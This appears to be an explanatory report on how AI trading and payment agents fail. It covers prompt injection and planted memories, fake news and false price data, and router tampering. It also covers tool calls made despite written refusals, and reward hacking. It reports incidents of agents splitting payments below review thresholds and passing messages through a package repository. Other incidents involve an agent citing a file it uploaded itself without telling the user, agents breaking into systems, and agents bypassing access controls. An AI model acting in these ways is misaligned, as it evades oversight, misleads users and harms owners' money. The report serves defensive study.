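Bankr disclosed the later theft on 19 May, saying that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to repay all losses. The Merkle (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), the total was unconfirmed, some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000.

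The cause of this theft is less clear. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, attributed it to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But his post, reproduced by The Merkle, relies on weak evidence, because it takes that explanation from a reply by Bankr's bot. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account and suspected that the attacker had accessed the private keys some other way. Bankr told affected users to check their devices for malware and create new wallets with new recovery phrases. That advice fits stolen keys better than a deceived bot, although a cautious company might give it in either case.

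The Merkle also describes hidden Morse code as part of the 14-wallet theft. That detail appears in reports of the Grok theft two weeks earlier and probably applies only to that theft. The Grok theft is good evidence that attackers can use prompt injection to move real money. Until someone establishes how the attacker gained access to the 14 wallets, the later theft shows only that wallets attached to an AI service are attractive targets.

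### Memories that an attacker has written

An injected instruction can also take effect long after the agent has read it. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), researchers at Princeton studied ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents. ElizaOS saves successful transactions in a memory database and adds them to the model's input each time it handles a request. They found that a defence that stopped basic prompt injection did not protect against false entries in this memory. An attacker who could write to the database could add false records of similar past transfers, so that a malicious request looked routine.

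The attacker did not necessarily need access to the database. On the chat service Discord, the researchers hid a false history in harmless conversation that ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and gave no sign of noticing anything else, but it had stored the false history in its memory. The researchers showed that a memory planted this way on Discord could affect a different user of the same agent on X. A filter that examined only the second user's message would have found nothing wrong with it.

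Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to trading in *TradeTrap*. They gave agents $5,000 each and replayed one month of US share prices. In one test, they added invented trades to the file where an agent tracks its holdings. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81% without the false records and 1.88% with them. One that followed a fixed sequence of steps gained 0.99% without them and lost 0.17% with them. The losses built up gradually, so an owner watching the account could easily have attributed them to poor trading.

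Researchers now treat false memories as a standard threat. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rates 15 published trading-agent designs on criteria that include memory manipulation as well as prompt injection and tool misuse.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results in *FinVault* for both single attacks and sets of eight. They built 31 simulated financial workplaces, including lending, insurance and payments, with databases that the agents could change. Specialists defined 107 ways an agent might break the rules, such as approving a fraudulent application or skipping an authorisation check, and tried to induce each one with eight techniques, including injected instructions, role play, encoded text and impersonation of someone in authority. An attack counted as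 successful only if it led to an observable violation, and not merely to worrying text from the model.

| Model | Single attacks that succeeded | Single attacks in payment scenarios | Weaknesses that fell to at least one of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
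| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

About one attack in fifteen succeeded against the best model, and one in two against the worst. GPT-5-Mini, though the small version of its generation, did clearly better than OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Much of this improvement probably comes from developers' training, and an owner who switches from a weak model to a strong one does reduce the risk.

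However, eight attempts were much more effective than one. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 26.2%. It would have reached about 43% if all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, so some weaknesses must have been hard to exploit with almost any technique, while others could be exploited with several. The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 against single attacks but worse against sets of eight. An attacker can make far more than eight attempts on an agent that reads public posts or incoming email, and usually loses almost nothing when one fails.

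The researchers prepared these attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model's responses, so the rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Attacks using encoded text, the category that would include Morse code, succeeded in 27.1% of attempts against GPT-4o and 9.3% against Gemini-Flash-Preview. Yang and colleagues also tried separate safety classifiers and found a severe trade-off between catching attacks and letting legitimate requests through.

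Most of the models in *FinVault* date from 2025, and newer ones are probably harder to deceive but still not immune. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which injected instructions succeeded against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. They also calculate, from published success rates, that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten other agents read, even if all of them ran the frontier model that best resisted injection in a test called LivePI. If each agent reads the hostile message once, such an outbreak requires more than one reader in ten to obey it, which would put the best model's failure rate above 10% per attempt. This is only a rough inference from a simple model of contagion.

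A second language model that supervises the first can be vulnerable too. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a team of trading agents in which a model acting as risk manager made the final decision. They left the risk manager's standing instructions in place but added text to its input that claimed the authority to suspend risk controls. This succeeded on 95.5% of the days when they tried to force a sale and 98.9% of the days when they tried to force a purchase. An attacker would need access to the system's internals to do this, and the underlying model, GPT-4.1, is not recent. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model acting as risk manager as a hard limit.

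### News that contains no instruction

A trading agent's job is to react to news, so one that sells after reading a false report is doing what its owner asked. This now matters outside the laboratory because the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with agentic trading by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how well this kind of attack works. Their attacker could only publish posts and did not know the agent's model or instructions. The main target was a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The agent received market data and news about one of 15 US stocks, then chose to buy, sell or hold. Over roughly 10,000 decisions, injected commands changed the agent's order 14% of the time, while fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. Two short invented reports worked every time on all 15 stocks. A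 successful attack typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power.

Any change in the order counted as a success, even one in the number of shares, and the attacked runs had a little more randomness than the baseline. These factors may have inflated the 62%, but they cannot explain most of it, because they applied equally to the injected commands, which changed only 14% of orders.

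The agent reacted strongly to the style of a report. When the researchers removed a named source or an urgent label from a successful fake, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. Training a model to give less weight to such signs of credibility would also make it discount genuine breaking news, which contains them too. An attacker can easily add them to a fake, so nobody can reliably tell a true report of a chief executive's arrest from an invented one by the text alone. Using a more capable model did not solve this. GPT-4o resisted some simpler forms of manipulation completely, but false factual claims still succeeded 93% of the time, and the reasoning model GPT-5 did no better.

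Newer models have the same weakness. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three models from 2026 (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position in one stock and a single fake headline. All three sold the entire position. They did the same after reading the false press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

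The Emulex case also shows that false news could move financial markets long before language models existed. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press account on Twitter and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Neither paper compares agents with human traders, so these experiments don't show that agents are more gullible. But an agent may place its order before any person has had time to question the report.

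Na and colleagues got a different ranking of the two kinds of attack. In their team of trading agents, planted news steered 19% to 22% of the available decisions to the attacker's choice, and planted instructions steered 24% to 30%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 62% and 14% above, because Na and colleagues counted only changes to the specific action the attacker wanted, altered only a tenth of the material, and passed it through several agents before a decision. The difference between their two rates was also small enough to be due to chance. Both attacks seem to work often, and which one works better seems to depend on the system.

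Having several models check one another may help, depending on how they are organised. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false news succeeded 74% of the time when the agents debated as equals, but only 9% of the time when they reported to a central agent. In the second arrangement, the invented story still appeared in the intermediate agents' reports, but the agent making the final trade declined to act on it, so the protection still depended on a language model's judgement.

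How researchers present the false material also affects the result. Attacks on one safety-trained model never succeeded when the test labelled the text as adversarial, which real attackers don't do. When the researchers mixed the same text into a normal news feed, 46% of attacks succeeded.

A better defence might be to check where a report came from and whether independent outlets confirm it. None of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena examined describes doing both. These checks take time, and an agent that waits for confirmation loses some of the advantage of trading quickly on news.

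An attack that changes an agent's decision may cause little or no financial loss. Na and colleagues calculated the effect of attacks on a $100,000 portfolio. The typical successful attack on the risk manager did not change the portfolio's final value, and the average loss was only $43 per attempt. Most single trades on a single day have little effect, but an attacker who knows in advance when the agents will sell can choose a day and a stock for which the trade matters.

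### False prices and false balances

In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues also tested false data by replacing the agent's price service with one they controlled. On one day it reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the service reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, the agent behaved as though it still owned the Apple shares it had sold. The purchase and the sale would both have been reasonable if the prices had been real, and neither involved an instruction that a well-trained model should have refused.

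The most expensive failure came from a false account balance. The researchers altered the software that reported an agent's holdings to it, while the true records stayed correct. The agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps kept reading that it held a stock, so it kept selling. Once it had sold everything, further sales became short positions, which lose money when the price rises. The price rose, and the agent's $5,000 fell to $1,928.82, a loss of 61%.

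The more flexible agent received the opposite error. It kept reading that it held none of the stock, so it kept buying more. Its return increased from 7.81% to 9.83% because the market happened to rise that month. An owner who judged the agent by its profits would have thought it was working well, although it had built up a much riskier position than its data showed.

These results come from a single month without trading fees, so the exact returns are weak evidence. In the fake-news test, for example, the fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with false news, compared with about 0.9% in clean runs elsewhere in the paper. The false-balance result is more convincing because the mechanism is easy to follow and would operate in any month. An outsider who can only publish posts could not carry out that attack, but an ordinary software fault, such as a balance that fails to update, could have the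 same effect. A limit on short positions would have stopped the losses only if it used the true records.

### Changes made after the model has answered

Even a model that resists every hostile input cannot protect a command after sending it. Many agents reach the model through a router, an intermediary service that gives developers access to several models through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model provider, so it can read every request and response. If the router changes the payee in a tool call on the way back, the agent cannot detect the change.

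*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites one study that found malicious routers in use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets, and another that showed how an intermediary can change a well-behaved response before the agent acts on it. Better model training would make no difference, but a list of approved payees in the wallet software would still work, as long as the wallet checks the command after it has passed through the router.

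## Conditions that training did not cover

An agent can also fail when nobody is attacking it, its owner's instructions are clear and everything it reads is true. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, a company might test its payment agent on a year of invoices from European suppliers and then open an office in Japan. The yen has no cents in everyday use, so an agent that has learned to read the last two digits of a long number as cents will pay ¥1,200 on an invoice for ¥120,000.

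### How far a tested failure rate can move

Let P be the mix of situations in testing and Q the mix in use. Let F be the set of situations in which the agent fails, so that P(F) is the failure rate in testing and Q(F) is the failure rate in use. Then

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

The last term, the total variation distance, measures how much the two mixes differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any single set of situations, and it runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. F is one of those sets, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest gap. (The bound also holds if the agent fails only some of the time in a given situation.)

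Suppose the agent failed on 1 in 100,000 invoices in testing. The tests included no invoices from Japan, but 1 in 100 now comes from there. If the agent fails on all of those, its overall failure rate would be about 1%, a thousand times the tested rate. At 10,000 payments a day, it would make about 100 mistakes a day instead of one every ten days.

This figure is an upper limit, which the agent would reach only if it failed on every Japanese invoice. If it fails on one in ten of them, the overall rate is about 0.1%. If it fails on one in a thousand, the overall rate only doubles, even though the agent is a hundred times worse on Japanese invoices than on the rest. The actual rate may be far below the limit, because in ordinary use no attacker is choosing new situations to make the agent fail. But the test results can't show which of these rates is correct, because they contain no information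 about Japanese invoices.

The distance is also hard to measure. Two long documents are almost never identical, so a word-for-word comparison would put the distance close to 1, and the bound would be useless. An engineer has to group situations instead by features such as currency, amount and type of supplier, and the grouping may leave out the feature that makes the agent fail.

The formula also holds only if the agent stays the same. If the owner trains the model further or the provider replaces it, the tested rate is for the old agent, and the bound doesn't apply to the new one until someone tests it.

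### From refusing in conversation to acting through tools

Developers do much of their safety training and testing on conversations, in which the right response to a harmful request is a written refusal. An agent can also respond with a tool call, and training a model to write refusals does not necessarily teach it to avoid making harmful calls.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an early test by Kumar and colleagues in which harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the model controlled a web browser, they succeeded 74% of the time without any special technique. Researchers have since found similar gaps in newer models.

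*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in finance and five other regulated fields, using requests that the rules forbade, most of them framed manipulatively. In the finance scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 9% to 43% for the other five models, including GPT-5.2. All six models sometimes refused in writing but made a forbidden call in the same run. This still happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs when the standing instructions told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

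The forbidden actions were mostly attempts to read or export confidential records, and the researchers scored the refusal in the model's final message, after its tool calls had finished. A refusal at that point may still prevent some of the harm if the model has fetched a record without revealing it, but not if the model has already made a payment that cannot be reversed.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models with tools, including ones for placing share orders and making wire transfers. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, and looked at the requests each model had refused in chat.

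| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools, Qwen3-14B was more than twice as likely to go ahead. An owner comparing them on a chat benchmark would not have seen this difference. Both are fairly small open models. The requests in the tool tests also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

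To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. The pattern was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. The researchers then reset the pattern to its chat level. In four models this removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. In Gemma it removed 90%, but almost always because the model stopped making calls. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The models' learned refusal behaviour seems to influence whether they act more than how safely they act.

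Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, which accounts for most of its lead over the other models. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This is a particular problem for financial agents, because owners deploy them to act and are likely to write instructions that encourage action. When the instructions encouraged proactive tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused in writing.

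These tests show that a model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will handle payments, even when the request is nearly the same. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary invoices, because they all use requests that a model should refuse, whereas most owners of payment agents ask for legitimate things.

### What further training for profit can change

An owner may want a model that trades better than the developer's, and the obvious method is to reward it for making money. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on Chinese financial news from July 2024 to June 2025, rewarding it according to how far the shares it chose beat the market over the next ten days. They then tested it on the Chinese and US markets from July to October 2025, and used a second language model to judge whether the evidence supported the first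 model's reasoning.

| Training | Return, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Rewarded for returns only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Rewarded for returns and sound reasoning | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 8.0% |

Training on returns alone raised the model's profits in the market it had trained on, but also made it invent far more of its justifications. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Share returns are noisy, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good analysis. The model can learn which shares did well during the training period, buy them again and make up a reason. That shortcut helps little in the American market, where the model earned less than it had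 before the extra training.

Including a score for sound reasoning in the reward is a sensible remedy, but some formulas encourage bad reasoning. Suppose the reward is the percentage return multiplied by a reasoning score between 0 and 1. On a trade that loses 10%, a score of 0.9 gives a reward of −9 and a score of 0.3 gives −3, so training favours worse reasoning on losing trades. When Sun and colleagues tested this version, the average score was 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. Their preferred version multiplies losses by 2 minus the score instead. The same scores then give −11 and −17, so better reasoning increases the reward on losing trades as well as profitable ones. With this version, the average score on losing trades was 0.97.

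The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because a model trained to raise a judge's score can be expected to do well on that score. In the US market, the model with no further training still had a higher average return than either trained version, although its lead over the better one was well within the variation between runs. The test also covered only four months, in which both markets rose.

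Sun and colleagues did not test whether the model still followed its earlier safety training. Other researchers have found that further training can weaken the effect of safety training, sometimes on subjects far from those in the new examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues later got a similar effect by training smaller models on risky financial advice.

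Those examples were deliberately bad, and an honest firm would not knowingly train on them. But a firm that collects its most profitable past trades as training examples will include some reckless ones that happened to make money, and a model can learn recklessness from them without anyone intending it.

### Markets missing from the data

Market conditions can change even if nobody alters the model. The portfolio networks that Yıldız and colleagues trained to follow an investment mandate broke its rules on 4.8% of days overall but on 25.2% of crisis days. Crisis days made up about 7% of the test period, so the rate on other days must have been roughly 3%. If half the days in a future year were crisis days and the two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 14%, three times the tested figure.

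The mix of days in that year would differ from the mix in the test by about 43 percentage points, so the shift bound would allow a breach rate of up to 48%. The estimate of 14% is much lower because the test included enough crisis days to show how the networks behave on such days. If the test left out a type of market, an owner can't make a similar estimate for it and has only the shift bound.

Many studies of trading agents do not clearly guard against simpler errors. Xia and colleagues' survey includes 80 systems that researchers had tested by letting them trade, in simulation or otherwise. Researchers reported a time-consistent split, which keeps later data out of the training, for only 50 of these systems, and explicit transaction costs for only 47. A language model may also have been trained on text about the test period. If its training data described a crash, its "prediction" of that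 crash is not evidence of how it would handle the next one. To avoid this problem, researchers can test only on data from recent months, which is why Sun and colleagues could not test their model across several types of market.

Simulations can also leave out some of the costs of trading. In *OOM-RL*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe 20 months of trading with real money at their own firm, using software that language-model agents helped write. An early strategy, which traded less liquid Chinese shares every day and had a turnover of 6,700% a year, did very well in simulation. In the live market, each one-way trade cost about 0.08% in fees and worse prices, and Liu and Chen report that these costs wiped out the simulated advantage.

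At that turnover, a cost of 0.08% per trade comes to about 5% of the portfolio a year, or 11% if each unit of turnover includes both a sale and a purchase. That is a serious loss, but it would not erase a very large advantage, so the simulation was probably wrong about more than costs. The firm later moved to weekly trading and reported good results over 94 trading days. A person made that change after discussing the losses with the model, and it did not involve retraining the model.

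A public trial with real money shows how hard such results are to interpret. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Qwen3 Max finished about 22% ahead, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Each model had only one run of a little over two weeks, in a single market, and some used borrowed money to take larger positions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model would do better in another month.

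### Long operation and lost memory

Most tests last minutes, while an owner may leave an agent running for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a small daily fee. Ordering stock, setting prices and collecting the money were simple tasks, but the models had to keep doing them for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried the task. Yet every model failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and the models rarely recovered.

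Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the record of past events became too long for the model to process at once. A larger memory would therefore probably not have prevented them. A more likely explanation is that an early mistake stays in the text and influences everything the model writes afterwards, so the agent gradually creates a situation unlike any in its training.

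Anthropic and Andon Labs then ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It sold some goods below cost and gave discounts when customers asked for them. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Newer models did better in a later phase, which Anthropic partly credited to better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price.

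The clearest case of a costly memory failure is Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency and had its own X account. Its operator, Nik Pash, gave his version of events in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. For weeks he had run the agent without money, and it had talked only to him. Then, within a few days in February 2026, he gave it a wallet holding $50,000, a public account and access to trading services. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

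The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people on X who asked for money. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. OpenClaw, the software around the model, normally prompts the agent to save important facts when a conversation grows too long, but the crash did not trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

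Those conversations restored the agent's habit of giving away tokens but not its knowledge that it already owned 52 million of them. When someone asked for four SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

Reports of the size of the loss differ widely. Pash gives roughly $450,000 in one place and $400,000 in another. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. The agent's post, which ForkLog quotes, called it "a quarter million dollars", and Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) repeats that figure. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold all the tokens for about $40,000, and the same number of tokens was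 later worth almost $550,000.

Much of the disagreement between the published figures probably comes from multiplying 52 million tokens by different prices. Selling that many thinly traded tokens pushes down their price, so no single price applies to all of them. The $40,000 is less than a tenth of most published figures, but it is the best evidence of what the tokens could have fetched in a quick sale that day. An owner who could wait might have got more.

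The accounts also differ on the cause. The OECD's AI-generated summary and Finder both describe an agent that misread a request or instruction. Pash says the agent understood the request but was wrong about what it held. His account is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent its entire balance, though he is the only person known to have examined the agent's records. He found no sign of prompt injection.

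The model could have made this payment without any goal its owner would have objected to, since small gifts were allowed. Better training might have helped, because a more careful model might have detected that $300 could not have bought tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the weeks of trial use had not included a crash, a new session or a large gift from strangers, let alone all three together. A wallet rule capping each transfer at a small share of the wallet's holdings would have stopped the payment regardless of what was in the agent's memory.

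### When the model changes

Providers regularly replace and retire models, so an agent that runs for a year may switch models during that time. The owner's instructions usually stay in place but may work differently on the new model. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, telling models to call tools proactively made forbidden calls more common in five of the six. In the sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model used tools less. The researchers could not explain why.

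Instructions meant to make an agent safer also vary in their effect between models. Adding a reminder to check authorisation raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, from 23% to 60% for GLM-4.7, and from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. An owner who tuned such a reminder on one model and then switched to another could lose much of its benefit, even with the same wording.

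A new version can also be better on average and still fail in new places. Suppose an update eliminates nine-tenths of an agent's old mistakes but introduces an error on refunds, which the old version always handled correctly. If refunds are large, the company may lose more money even though the overall failure rate falls. Owners therefore need to retest the payments that matter most to them after each update, even if the provider reports an improvement.

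### How well stronger models carry over

A developer can reasonably reply that these failures come from narrow training and older models. Broader training covers more situations, and a more capable model should handle the rest better because it can work out what the owner would want.

There is some evidence that training on text can influence actions that the training never mentions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and then tested them with a tool that fetched web pages. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer harmful tool calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, however. Before this training, a third of harmful calls had come with a written refusal. The test was also limited to fetching web pages, which is a much milder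 action than sending money.

Progress is clearer in long simulations. Andon Labs later released a harder version of its vending test, which covers a simulated year and again starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Much of this increase probably reflects real improvement in staying on task, but a high balance is not evidence that an agent stayed within its scope.

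A model's size alone is a poor predictor of whether it will still refuse harmful requests when it has tools. Llama-3.1-70B went ahead with 23% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat, while Command R 7B, a tenth of its size, went ahead with 10%. The smaller model's rate was lower partly because it used tools less often, even for harmless requests.

*Trade-R1* also reports trading results that fit this reply less well. Sun and colleagues tested three leading general models without training them any further. On the Chinese market, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 5.6%, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the American market, the rates for Gemini and Claude hardly changed, but DeepSeek-R1's rose to 37.1%. So a strong model can perform almost as well in new conditions, as the reply would lead us to expect, but another may not, and the Chinese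 hallucination rates did not show which model would do worse. Scores for sound reasoning in China were not a reliable guide either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.58, well below Gemini's 0.82, but Claude scored lower still, at 0.54, and its hallucination rate held steady.

When an agent moves to a new market, gets a new tool or runs on a new model, its owner should treat the failure rate as unknown and limit how much money the agent can access until there are results from the new conditions. Better models make a good outcome more likely, but the old test results cannot confirm it.

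## Sequences of actions that nobody foresaw

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that would each pass inspection. For example, a company might let its agent pay any approved supplier up to $5,000 without review. The agent could then empty the account within a day through payments that all follow the rule. Much safety training and many automatic checks judge one action at a time, so they can miss harm that comes only from the combination.

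### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose the company's account holds $200,000, and its payment software holds any payment of $5,000 or more for a person to review. A supplier sends an invoice for $190,000. The agent tries to pay it and the software holds the payment, but the owner has instructed the agent to pay suppliers promptly. The agent then sends 38 payments of $4,900 and one of $3,800. The software holds none of them, because the payee is on the approved list and every amount is below the threshold. At 10,000 transactions a day, the 39 payments take less than six minutes.

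A reviewer would probably notice an invoice that duplicates one the company paid last week, but no reviewer sees it if the payment is below the approval threshold. A threshold of T limits the damage from one payment to T, but the damage from m payments can reach m × T. A check based only on the current payment also can't distinguish the thirtieth identical payment of $4,900 from the first. It would need a running total, for example to enforce a limit on cumulative spending.

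People split payments too. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. Lawmakers had to prohibit the pattern because each deposit is legal on its own.

A running total of spending doesn't catch every harmful combination. Suppose an agent manages $100,000 worth of a crypto token. It may borrow up to 75% of the value of any tokens it newly pledges as collateral, and it may use the loan to buy more of the same token. The owner also forbids holdings worth more than twice the owner's own money. The agent pledges its tokens, borrows, buys more tokens, pledges those and borrows again:

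| Loan | Amount borrowed | Tokens held afterwards | Holdings ÷ owner's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $75,000 | $175,000 | 1.75 |
| 2 | $56,250 | $231,250 | 2.31 |
| 3 | $42,188 | $273,438 | 2.73 |

Every loan respects the 75% limit, and every purchase is of an approved asset. The agent breaks the owner's rule with loan 2, but that loan is smaller than loan 1, so a reviewer looking at each loan separately would have had less reason to question it. After loan 3, a 20% fall in the token's price would cost the owner about $54,700 instead of $20,000. A $150,000 cap on purchases would not have prevented the breach, because the agent had bought only $131,250 of tokens by then. The check has to track holdings relative to the owner's money, and someone has to realise in advance that this ratio matters.

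Permissions that look ordinary separately can be risky in combination. An agent that is allowed both to update supplier records and to pay any supplier on record can enter a new account number and send money to it. Accountants guard against this by giving the two tasks to different people, so a company that gives both to one agent removes that safeguard.

Agents can also use an approved resource in a way its owner never considered. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a package repository, a service meant for downloading software. A list of approved destinations would not have flagged this, because the repository was on the list. The paper suggests a rule that would let agents read from the repository but not write to it. That rule would work, but someone would first have to recognise that writing to the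 repository is a risk.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a milder case. A model used code to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. The user had asked for a source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it without telling the user. Nobody had authorised the upload, but working out an answer, saving a file and citing a page are all routine. An agent that did this in a finance department could support a payment request with a document it had written itself.

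### How quickly sequences multiply

If an agent has k choices at each of m steps, the number of possible sequences is k multiplied by itself m times, or k^m. With ten choices at each step, a million training runs could cover at most the following shares:

| Steps | Possible sequences | Largest share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 100% |
| 7 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.01% |
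| 20 | 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

A million runs is realistic. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME on more than a million recorded runs, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. But ten choices per step is far too few for a payment agent. An agent that can pay any of 200 suppliers any of 100 amounts has 20,000 choices for a single payment and eight trillion possible sequences of three payments.

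These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Most of the sequences are pointless, and many are equivalent, since it rarely matters which of two unrelated invoices an agent pays first. Training also doesn't need to cover every sequence. A model trained not to split payments to avoid review may apply that lesson to a supplier it has never dealt with.

Nobody can check every combination of actions to confirm that what an agent learned in training always carries over. If an agent has 50 permitted actions, an engineer could review all 1,225 pairs of different actions, but there are more than two million sets of five. Developers can write training examples for the dangerous combinations they think of, but the rest appear in the data only by chance.

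Reinforcement learning partly fills this gap, because the model tries sequences that no developer wrote. It can also make unwanted sequences more common if the score depends mainly on whether the task was completed. Suppose the approved method completes a task in 60% of runs and an unauthorised shortcut completes it in 90%. The grader gives one point for a completed task, but zero if it detects the shortcut, which it does in a quarter of the runs that use it. The shortcut then earns an average of 0.675 points and the approved method 0.60, so training favours the shortcut. If the grader instead gave minus one point when it detected the shortcut in a successful run, the shortcut's average would fall to 0.45 and training would favour the approved method.

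In an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that earlier scoring programs had probably rewarded cheating they did not detect. He suspects that this contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini also describes a separate incident in which an automated grader marked some of a model's responses correct although the model had bypassed a government website's access controls to get the data.

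### Judging a run as a whole

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, so the company paused internal use. It concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable.

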